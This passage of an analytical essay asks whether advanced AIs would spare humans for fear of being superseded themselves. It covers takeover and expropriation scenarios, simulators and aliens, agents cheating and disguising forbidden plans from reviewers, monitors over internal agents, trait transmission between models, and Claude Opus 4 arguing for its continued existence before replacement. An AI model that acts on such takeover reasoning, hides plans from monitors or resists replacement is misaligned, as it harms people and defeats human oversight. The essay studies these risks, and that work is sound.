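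A great deal depends on whom an ageing AI would identify with. Robbing humans is a threat to it if it sees them as earlier members of a series that it also belongs to, but not if it sees humans and AIs as separate groups. Grace therefore recommends a wide range of robots and mixtures of robot and human, with friendships and trade between humans and machines, and warns against separate laws for the two. This is also Hanson's answer. Assadi expects AIs to join mixed organisations gradually, which would make the groups less distinct, but concedes that humans would be in more danger if they suddenly met a distinct and very powerful society of AIs.

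AIs could also dispossess humans without breaking any law. *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that they might persuade humans to sign their property away. AIs could also vote for taxes on land and raw materials that efficient data centres could afford but families could not. If these taxes exceeded humans' investment returns by 5 percent of their wealth each year, humans would have less than 8 percent of their wealth left after fifty years. An AI would not need to fear such taxes unless it expected to become as unproductive as humans when it was old.

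Competition might eliminate small concessions to humans even if every AI began by making them. If sparing humans used 1 percent of an AI's resources in each generation, a lineage that spared them would be about 37 percent as large after 100 generations as an otherwise identical one that didn't. If it used a millionth, the difference would be about 0.01 percent. This is less of a problem for Hanson's argument than for a hope that AIs will be kind, because under a well-enforced law the AIs that rob others would fall behind. But enforcement takes resources, and every AI would prefer that the others provide them.

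Human property might also survive for a reason other than fear. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* thought AIs might follow their developers' written rules, which would include obeying the law. The present economy could then carry on into the new one, partly because rich and powerful people would want it to. Others replied that today's models don't follow their rules that reliably, and that new elites often overthrow old ones when technology changes. If the commenter is right, AIs will respect property because their developers succeeded in aligning them, and the obsolescence argument isn't needed.

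### Many generations in one year

Rapid turnover gives AIs more reason to fear being overtaken, but also more chances to break the law. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a world of "ems", computer emulations of human brains. According to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and those that last have a useful career of perhaps a century, as they experience it, before they must retire to a slower speed. That century would take about five weeks of ordinary time. A working em would therefore have a clear interest in how ems treat slower minds.

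Bryan Caplan quotes the book's "reasonable hope" that "ordinary humans become the retirees of this new world", and replies in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that this arrangement can't last. He calculates that even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over one human year is about 40 percent, which implies about 100 generations a year. Over two years, the chance would be about 64 percent.

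Hanson answered that a reasonable hope is not a guarantee. He expects the em era to last only a year or two and says he can't tell what would follow. After debating Hanson in public, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant "at most" 30 percent, which still allows that the law might fail humans quickly.

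Caplan assumes in his calculation that the risk is the same in every generation. The risk might fall if each peaceful generation made the law more secure, or rise as humans mattered less. But the calculation still illustrates that humans need mercy from every generation because they are at the bottom from the start, while an AI needs it only from the agents that exist after it has been overtaken.

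### When everyone knows who will be last

Suppose progress eventually stops, and no law or coalition can punish the last AI. If everyone knows in advance which AI will be last, the protective norm unravels just as Good's Meta-Golden Rule would. The last AI will take what it wants from its predecessor, whatever the predecessor's record, so the predecessor has no reason to keep the norm either, and so on back to the first AI.

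However many AIs will follow, the first should see that it will gain nothing from restraint, provided that each AI knows which one will be last and knows that the others know.

Filan suggested to Assadi that there could be a last AI, because designers would at some point have found every improvement that physics allows. Assadi replied that economies also change for social reasons, such as better ways of running companies or even fads. The AI best suited to one fad might not be best for the next, so an AI with a perfect physical design could still become obsolete.

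Assadi also argued that an AI which nothing could overtake might still not be free to rob. He and Filan discussed a world where the best AIs do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do the other 40. If the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might fear for themselves and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan objected that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and use their computers to run more copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might threaten to destroy those computers first, and that small, cheap models might always be better for simple, repetitive jobs. If he is right, even the last AI would have a reason to follow the norm against robbery, so the norm wouldn't collapse just because that AI has no successor to fear.

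If nobody knows where the line ends, the norm can hold even with an unbound last AI. Let h be the chance that the next agent is both final and unbound. A good record is worthless against such an agent, so it helps only in the remaining 1 − h of cases. If the AI is certain to be superseded, p is 1 and keeping the norm pays when

**(1 − h) × d × L > c**

If d = 0.1, L = 0.8 and c = 0.01, the left side is (1 − h) × 0.08, which exceeds 0.01 when h is below 0.875. Keeping the norm therefore benefits the AI at any h below that threshold. An AI could think there was a 75% chance that the next agent would be final and merciless, and still have a selfish reason to protect the weak.

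The limit depends on how much the AI gives up and how much its record counts:

| Share given up (c) | Highest h if d = 0.1 | Highest h if d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.375 | Never pays |
| 1 percent | 0.875 | Never pays |
| 0.1 percent | 0.9875 | 0.875 |
| A millionth | 0.9999875 | 0.999875 |

(L is 0.8 throughout.)

Agents may all be sure that the line will end and still keep the norm, because each may think its own superseder is unlikely to be the final one. If h is 0.1 for every agent, each agent before the end sees only a 10 percent chance that its superseder is final, even though the chance that a final agent has arrived is about 88 percent by the twentieth agent and more than 99 percent by the fiftieth.

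The calculation assumes that any superseder that isn't final will keep the norm, which may be false. Suppose everyone knows that h will be 0.3 for the first AI, 0.5 for the second, 0.7 for the third and 0.9 for the fourth. The fourth is over the limit and drops the norm. The third is under it, but its superseder will be either a final agent or the fourth AI, and neither will reward a good record. So the third drops the norm as well, then the second and the first. The norm can collapse while a final agent is still several generations away, because everyone can foresee a time when keeping it won't be in an AI's interest.

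If the date is uncertain, this collapse spreads back only as many generations as the AIs can see ahead. Suppose again that each new agent has a 10 percent chance of being final, but that AIs can see a final agent coming three generations ahead. The three agents before it will drop the norm. An AI that sees no final agent coming has only a 10 percent chance of being followed by one that sees a final agent coming, so it has nearly as much reason as before to keep the norm. With better forecasting, more generations would drop the norm.

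### Waiting for a singleton

A singleton that nobody can punish is a final, unbound agent, so the prospect of one weakens the argument for every AI that comes before it. The size of this effect depends more on when a singleton is likely to arrive than on whether one ever will. Suppose the chance is 60 percent, in line with Bostrom's view that a singleton is more likely than not. If that risk is spread evenly over the next 100 generations, the risk per generation, h, is only about 0.009. If it is spread over just the next five, h is about 0.17, and a good record is still worth 6.7 percent of what the AI values, which is more than the 1 percent it gives up to keep that record. AIs could abandon the norm early if they could see exactly when the singleton would arrive, or if they all thought it was about to.

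The prospect also makes becoming the singleton more attractive. Suppose a law-abiding AI has a 60 percent chance of mercy from an ordinary superseder and none from a final one, with L and c as before. It can expect to keep 67 percent of what it values if h is 0, but only 43 percent if h is 0.5. A bid for permanent supremacy would secure everything if it succeeded and lose 80 percent if it failed. To be worth making, the bid needs a chance of success above about 59 percent if h is 0, but only about 29 percent if h is 0.5.

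Each AI that prepares such a bid raises h for the others, which gives them more reason to prepare their own. Hanson's world is therefore stable only while its members believe that nobody is close to winning outright. One reader of his 2009 post wrote that people fear robots will create a singleton, and that any law meant to keep the peace "must include effective ways to prevent centralized power". AIs that expected to be overtaken would have a selfish reason to enforce such a law, and humans would benefit too, as long as the enforcers could stop whoever came closest to winning.

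## A ruler of Earth that may face stronger powers elsewhere

An AI that had ended all competition on Earth might still not be the strongest agent in existence. Bostrom points out that many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. Each would be supreme within its own reach and might not know about the others. A stronger agent elsewhere would still count towards the AI's exposure p.

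An AI that rules Earth may still face stronger powers elsewhere. This is the main answer to the objection that an AI without rivals has no reason to fear being superseded. Sparing humans may take so few of the AI's resources that even an unlikely stronger power could give it reason to do so. But that power would have to respond to how the AI had treated humans, and some kinds of stronger power could do this much more easily than others.

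### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences that dominate the cosmos. They might be civilisations the size of galaxies, superintelligences, gods, or simulators running our world on their computers. He thinks a host of some kind probably exists, because it could exist in several ways. An infinite universe that is much the same everywhere would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories of physics imply a vast number of universes. And if advanced civilisations run many simulations of histories like ours, most people with experiences like ours may be living in a simulation.

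He is far less sure that the part of the universe we can observe contains other civilisations, which he considers very uncertain and arguably not even likely. So the host may exist, but most of it may be out of reach and never able to destroy or dispossess an AI on Earth.

### Aliens that the AI may meet

If aliens are expanding through space, the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, according to Matolcsi (2024) in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If they were more common, they would already have conquered the Earth. An AI and an alien civilisation 100 million light years apart, expanding towards each other at almost the speed of light, would meet after about 50 million years.

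It is hard to say whether the aliens would then be stronger. In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a new AI assumes that any rival even a few days older will have an unbeatable advantage. One reader disagreed, arguing that an AI grows explosively while it takes over its surroundings and finds the easy improvements, but after that can grow only as fast as it reaches new stars. On this view, a good position would matter more than an early start, and many meetings would be between near equals.

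A weaker AI might not need mercy. Another reader suggested that if it could destroy 99 percent of the other side's star systems, it could bargain for about half of everything. If defence were easier than attack, it could only threaten to burn its own systems. Its survival would depend on the aliens' goodwill only if it couldn't do even that quickly, because it would then have nothing to bargain with.

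Aliens could find out how the AI had treated humans by asking any who were still alive, and might take this as a sign of how it would treat aliens. Bostrom suggests that a cooperative newcomer would be a valuable trading partner for the host, while a quarrelsome one would be unwelcome. But the aliens would also have 50 million years of more recent conduct to judge, and perhaps the means to read the AI's code, so the responsiveness d is probably very small here.

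### Simulators that may be watching

A simulator already has complete power over the AI it simulates, so it doesn't have to overtake it. Turchin credits Rolf Nelson with the most explicit early plan to use this power. In 2007, Nelson publicly promised that if humans built a friendly AI, it would simulate the hostile AI they might have built instead, and switch off that simulated AI if it destroyed the simulated humans. A real hostile AI then couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy.

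Turchin notes that a hostile AI might doubt that Nelson would ever have a friendly AI. Turchin's own version doesn't depend on Nelson's promise. He suggests that the AI may be in a test with an unknown number of levels, each a simulation inside another. An AI that broke out of one could never be sure that it had reached the real world, so it would always have to behave as if someone were watching.

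Matolcsi proposes a reward instead of a threat. Under this proposal, if humans build a safe superintelligence, their descendants would simulate many worlds in which an AI takes over. They would give ten real planets to each simulated AI that leaves humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, and at best a computer to run on to any that doesn't.

Let q be the chance that an AI is in one of these simulations. If it values only real planets, sparing humans gains it ten planets with probability q and loses it one, the Earth, with probability 1 − q. This is worth doing when 10q is more than 1 − q, so q has to be above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The threshold is this high, even though the Earth is worth little to an AI that could have galaxies, because the reward is only ten planets. If the simulators offered 1,000 planets, the threshold would fall to about 0.1 percent.

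An AI that mainly wanted to survive would have far more to lose. Matolcsi suggests that such an AI would have a 50 percent chance of survival if it spared the humans and no more than 25 percent if it harmed them. So d is at least 0.25, and L is close to 1. If sparing humans used up a billionth of what the AI valued, the AI would have reason to spare them even if the chance of being in such a simulation were only four in a billion.

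### Powers that the AI will never meet

Two agents who can never communicate may still be able to influence each other, if each can work out how the other thinks. This is acausal trade, so named because neither does anything that has a physical effect on the other. Bostrom describes how a host could use it to affect a region it doesn't control:

1. The host controls one region and the AI another.
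2. The AI cares about what happens in the host's region. It might want paperclips to exist everywhere, for example.
3. The host predicts how the AI will behave, and makes paperclips only if it expects the AI to follow the host's norms.
4. The AI works out that the host is doing this, and so has a reason to follow them.

Strictly speaking, such a host can't supersede the AI. The condition p × d × L > c still applies if p is the chance that the host exists and L is the share of what the AI values that the host controls. If the AI cares only about its own region, the host controls nothing it values, so L is zero.

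Alexander's story describes a bargain of this kind. Fearing that an older AI will destroy it, the new AI simulates the oldest one in the universe and offers to discuss terms of surrender. The older AI replies that it is frightened too. Only one superintelligence can be first, so each one expects, when it wakes, to find something older and stronger. They all commit to sparing weaker AIs before they know where they rank, and the strongest keeps its word. This would give the last agent in Good's Meta-Golden Rule a reason to follow the rule, if that agent decides as an updateless agent would.

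A reader of the story objected that an AI which valued every paperclip equally would refuse the bargain, because it would prefer a 50.001 percent chance of a universe full of paperclips to the certainty of half a universe. The objection is weaker if the strong AI only has to leave the weak one a single star system, but then the weak one gains little from the bargain.

The older AI also demands protection for living civilisations that have not yet built an AI, since one of them might be its future creator. The new AI protests that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". The older one answers that if it does exist, it will destroy any AI that hasn't made this promise. Another reader agreed with the protest, arguing that an AI could make peace with every existing AI and still conquer the civilisations that had yet to build one, as established firms might collude to keep newcomers out of a market.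 Even if the threat works, the promise mainly protects civilisations that haven't built their AI yet, so humans who had already built theirs would need a broader norm.

### How small a probability is enough?

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagines an AI that has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, the Earth takes up less than half a billionth of the sky, so letting sunlight through to it would reduce the AI's energy by that fraction. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he would still need a reason to pay.

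In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano estimated that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the total resources by killing humans. A larger loss might come from delay, because an AI that kept the Earth habitable couldn't build factories there as fast. Christiano guessed that this would slow it down by about a month rather than a year. Matolcsi uses Toby Ord's estimate that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach every year. If aliens were also taking territory, Matolcsi thinks a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million. The loss could be about three times that if there were aliens in every direction, since volume shrinks faster than distance, but it would still be tiny.

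Suppose that c is one part in a billion and L is 0.5. Then p × d has to exceed 0.000000001 ÷ 0.5, or two in a billion. Other assumptions give these thresholds:

| What the AI gives up | c | p × d must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| A year's delay, with no aliens | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| Sunlight for the Earth, for an AI with one star | 1 in 2.2 billion | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| One part in a billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 500 million |
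| A year's delay, with aliens expanding | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Delay and a risk from human-built rivals | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

(L is 0.5 throughout.)

If the AI saw a one in 1,000 chance of facing a stronger power, and a good record raised its chance of mercy by one in 10,000, p × d would be one in ten million, which is enough for every row except the last.

The last row matters because humans who have built one superintelligence may build another. Soares argues that killing humans would be easier than guarding against such a rival. If leaving them free gave the AI a one in 10,000 chance of losing everything to a rival, c would be at least one in 10,000, and p × d would have to exceed two in 10,000. Christiano thought a very powerful AI could control the danger using much less than a trillionth of its resources, but that killing most humans might be the easiest way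 for a weak AI to win a conflict.

The value of 0.5 for L is also high, because it assumes that a merciful superior would leave the AI with half of everything it valued. If strong agents spare the weak only because doing so takes few resources, the AI can expect to be left with little too, perhaps one star system out of billions. To a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, that is worth hardly more than the Earth was. If the AI gives up a billionth and can expect only a billionth in return, L equals c, and p × d would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible.

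So the small-probability argument works for an AI that would be largely satisfied with a small share, or for one whose superiors would give up far more for it than it gave up for humans. Bostrom thinks human values are quite easy to satisfy, since people would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1 percent chance of a hundred. He suspects that a host would prefer AIs with easily satisfied goals. Such AIs also have the most to gain from the norm, and humans have the least reason to fear them.

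### Powers that want something else

A stronger power might not care about humans, or might prefer them dead. For example, a simulator could be testing which AI conquers a planet fastest. Such a preference would lower d. Suppose the AI thinks there is a three in a million chance of a power that spares only AIs that protected the weak, and a two in a million chance of one that spares only AIs that didn't. The net value of p × d is then one in a million, which is still a thousand times c if c is a billionth. If the two chances were equal, these powers would give the AI no reason either way, and if the chances were reversed, they would give it a reason to kill. When so little is at stake for the AI, a very slight difference between the two chances could decide what happens to humans.

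Matolcsi thinks the difference would favour humans. The beings with the best reason to simulate the Earth are descendants of a civilisation like ours, and he expects those who had stayed friendly to humans to be at least as interested in doing so as AIs that had taken over. Bostrom suggests that powers with conflicting goals might still agree on common norms, as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. But he doesn't claim that these norms would protect the weak, and they might give more votes to older or more powerful civilisations. He also considers that a host made up mostly of AIs that had escaped their makers' control and ended up with the same goal as one another might welcome another AI like them.

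Turchin argues that killing humans is different because it is irreversible. An AI that spares them can still kill them later if it finds a reason to. This is a good reason to wait while the evidence is unclear, but not to protect humans permanently.

An AI might also refuse to act on such small probabilities. Pascal's wager holds that one should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth more than anything one gives up. An agent that accepted every argument of this form would be easy to exploit with outlandish promises. Turchin replies that some of these chances aren't small. He thinks an AI that accepts Bostrom's reasoning about simulations should put the chance that it is in one above 50 percent, and perhaps above 99 percent. That makes p large, but the AI still has to guess what the simulators want, so d may remain tiny.

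### Finding out first

An AI could try to find out whether anyone stronger exists before deciding what to do about humans. Seeing no aliens wouldn't prove there are none, because the AI would see distant regions as they were long ago. If aliens were expanding at 99 percent of the speed of light from 100 million light years away, it would see the first signs only about a million years before they arrived. Simulators would be even harder to rule out, because they could interfere with the AI's sensors and even its thoughts.

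Still, further thought might greatly reduce p × d without bringing it to zero. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for following norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, and that a better-informed civilisation might no longer have those reasons.

Matolcsi tries to avoid this problem by making the AI commit early. To earn the reward, the AI must change its own code so that it can never harm humans, before it is intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it investigates first, it doesn't get the reward. Later, as it spreads through space, it may become nearly certain that its world is real, but by then it can't go back on the commitment. This works only if the AI can make a commitment that survives all its later upgrades, which Matolcsi concedes would basically require it to solve the alignment problem for itself.

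An early commitment also comes when c is highest, because a young AI has rivals to beat and humans who might still stop it. At that point the AI knows least about who else might exist. Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a hurry might use weapons of mass destruction to take over, since a few lost planets would matter much less to it than being first.

### Keeping a record of humanity instead

The stronger power might be satisfied with something less than living humans. In the same discussion with Christiano, Soares says it is plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners. The AI could then kill everyone, use the whole Earth, and still have something to offer anyone who wanted humans to exist. Turchin's reason for the AI to wait, that killing humans is irreversible, would also no longer hold.

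This option lowers d, because the AI will compare sparing humans with storing them rather than with wiping out every trace of them. If nine in ten of the powers that cared about humans would accept a record, only the remaining tenth would give the AI a reason to leave people alive.

Matolcsi would give up to two planets for scanned minds living in a virtual world, and ten for leaving people alone on Earth. Sparing humans would then earn the AI eight more planets than scanning them, which would make it worthwhile if q were above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This threshold is only slightly higher than before because he offers so little for the scans. Aliens who knew humans only as a curiosity might see no reason to give more for the originals than for the scans.

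### Who would pay?

Nate Soares has also argued that decision theory won't make an AI treat humans well. Some decision theories recommend that an agent cooperate with others it will never meet, but only when their choices depend on its own and cooperating gets it more of what it wants. If the humans an AI has defeated have nothing to offer, someone else would have to give the AI something it wants in exchange for sparing them.

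In Matolcsi's plan, humans in other worlds where AI turned out well provide the reward. One version relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Soares doubts that enough branches would succeed. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares supposes that humans would have needed 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. Humans would then succeed in only about one branch in 38 billion trillion, and all the survivors' matter would hardly be enough to trade for a single star for the losers. Running more simulations would help only if the survivors gave away more in total, because an AI that values real planets cares about how many it can expect to receive.

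Matolcsi replies that the successful humans don't have to come from our present situation. They could come from a world that resembled ours 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to have thought of the same plan. The success rate among those may be much higher.

Soares also suspects that successful humans would rather keep their planets for themselves. Matolcsi has the stronger argument here, because only a few people would have to be willing to give some up, and he says he would be one of them. Soares doesn't entirely rule out some kind of rescue, and in the discussion with Christiano he says he isn't confident that humans won't end up with a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

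If Matolcsi's plan worked, humans would survive because the stronger power was fond of humans in particular. The AI would not need to believe in a general rule protecting the weak, and it could destroy any other weaker species it found unless someone had offered it something in return for sparing that species too.

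## Today's language models and the versions that replace them

A ruler of Earth would have to guess whether anything stronger existed, but a stronger model will overtake each of today's language models, the systems trained on text that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The median lead is about seven weeks. An outdated flagship may not keep the easier work either. In the week that Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead, as PYMNTS reported, Meta released a cheap new model to do repetitive tasks while a bigger one plans.

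The exposure p is close to 1, but the developer decides when to replace a model, so the stronger model doesn't usually do anything to the old one. An outdated model might therefore need mercy from the humans who own it, rather than from the stronger model.

How much a model loses by being replaced depends on whether it turned out as its developer intended. The developer will try to give the next model the same intended qualities, so a model that cared only about being honest and useful would lose little. A model that had picked up some other goal in training could lose nearly everything, because the developer would try to keep that goal out of its successor. It is unclear whether present models have stable goals of either kind. If they do, the models that would lose the most from replacement are also the ones that humans most need to restrain.

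### How much of the building models already do

A model would be less exposed if it could control how its successor turned out. Models already help build their successors at Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says that last figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

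Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI, and the faster code must pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Mythos Preview is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, which left room for improvement, and asked various models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human's or the model's next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the human 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. At another 127 moments, when the human's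 move was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind it, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5. The upper levels are:

- **AL3:** AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction.
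- **AL4, or "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.
- **AL5:** AI identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, all without a human.

Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

Anthropic produced these figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

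In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Outsiders can't verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

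Even a model that led all of this work might have no influence over its successor's goals. An agent that makes training code run faster helps build the next model without affecting that model's goals. To affect them, the agent would have to change something like the training data or the rewards without anyone noticing.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked every action before an agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50. If a model tried to tamper with its successor, software would usually have to detect it before any person could.

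### Can one model align another?

An AI that builds a more capable successor has to supervise something cleverer than itself. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a version of this problem, in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic says the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

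Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could correct faults in other models. They chose ten, including deception, power seeking, agreeing with whatever the user believes and obeying harmful requests in disguise. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on small open-weight models, one fault at a time:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
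2. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks. It disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

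The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model went from 0.5 to 0.8 and a perfect score was 1, the method had closed 0.6 of the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if a method makes no progress on one of them, so an agent couldn't do well by improving results on only the easiest benchmark.

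For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

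A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to the position of a model facing replacement. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent.

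So a weaker model can correct a stronger one, at least for faults that people already know how to measure. This is weak evidence against Salib's claim that alignment comes last. But Opus 4.8 was only two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on Epoch AI's index, which is about seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

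Humans also chose the faults and the audit. To align a successor with its own goals, a model would need a test for those goals, and there is no ready-made test for goals spread across billions of weights. If a model could write one, though, the same search might train loyalty to the model as well as it trains honesty towards humans, since the procedure doesn't require the target to be good.

A model trying to secure a loyal successor would also have to hide what it was doing. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. These agents were only trying to raise a score, but deceiving a reviewer would also help a model secure a loyal successor. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid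 detection.

Even honest agents could fail to align their successors. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a programme in which each agent helps to align the next. They argue that much of the research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, so it may contain serious errors that both humans and agents miss, which would leave everyone wrongly confident that the next agent was aligned. Anthropic also raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

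The same errors could lead an AI that is aligning a successor with itself to think its expected loss L is close to zero when L is still large. Since an AI acts on its own estimate of L, it would then drop the protective norm although it still had reason to keep it, and humans would be no safer than if the estimate had been right.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Models can also pass traits to other models without anyone intending it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the unmodified model named the owl about 12 percent of the time, while the copy trained on the numbers named it more than 60 percent of the time.

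More worrying traits carried over too. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. When a model trained this way generated the numbers, the model that learned from them became more likely to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models, meaning the networks that developers begin with before giving them particular traits. Cloud and colleagues give a proof that helps to explain this. A simplified version supposes that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that acquiring the trait has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let J be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from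 the student's by about JΔ. One small step of training the student to copy the teacher moves the student's weights by a small multiple of JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher in this sense, whatever the input was about. This may be how a student picks up a liking for owls from lists of numbers. The guarantee no longer holds if the student starts with different weights, because its J is then different and its output also differs from the teacher's for other reasons.

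Passing on a trait in this way falls well short of aligning a successor. The effect tends to fail when the successor is built on a new base model. An upgrade built on the same base might inherit the trait, but the developer could remove it with further training. Cloud and colleagues mostly measured how models answered questions, which doesn't show what a far more capable system would do with the same trait. The teacher also didn't choose what to pass on or check that the student had acquired it. A student that inherited a wish to keep running would want to keep itself running, and might not care whether the teacher did.

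Developers have more reason to worry about it, because reading the data won't reveal the trait. In their study, Chen and colleagues banned training with the agents' own output to make the agents find real improvements, but the ban also largely closed this route.

### A rule against shaping successors

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, a document describing how it wants its models to think and behave. Under the January 2026 version, when Claude helps to develop other AI models, it should shape them only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions of the people it is working for. It should not steer them towards its own views about what training should aim for, or towards preserving its own traits or interests. Claude may decline the work or ask for clarification, but it should not undermine the work, for example by corrupting data. It should also keep the models it helps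 to build understandable to humans.

The rule therefore forbids Claude to align a successor with itself. A model that obeys the rule remains vulnerable to its successors, as the obsolescence argument requires, but a model that obedient hardly needs a selfish reason to spare humans. A model with its own goals might need such a reason, but if it could break the rule unnoticed, it could protect those goals more directly by passing them on to its successor.

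The rule lets Claude refuse openly, as Manheim recommends. It can do little to prevent subliminal learning, because a model may pass on a trait without trying to. Writing a rule into a constitution also doesn't guarantee that training will make a model follow it.

### What happens to retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model had about the development of later models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

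Safety was one of its reasons, because some Claude models had behaved harmfully in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to prevent it. Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when the replacement would not share its values. An AI that cared about preserving its goals would behave this way, but a model might also have learned this behavior from stories about AI.

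Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. It was largely neutral about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. In February 2026 Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it had retired the month before. It kept the model available to paying users and gave it a newsletter, because the model had expressed interest in continuing to share its thoughts.

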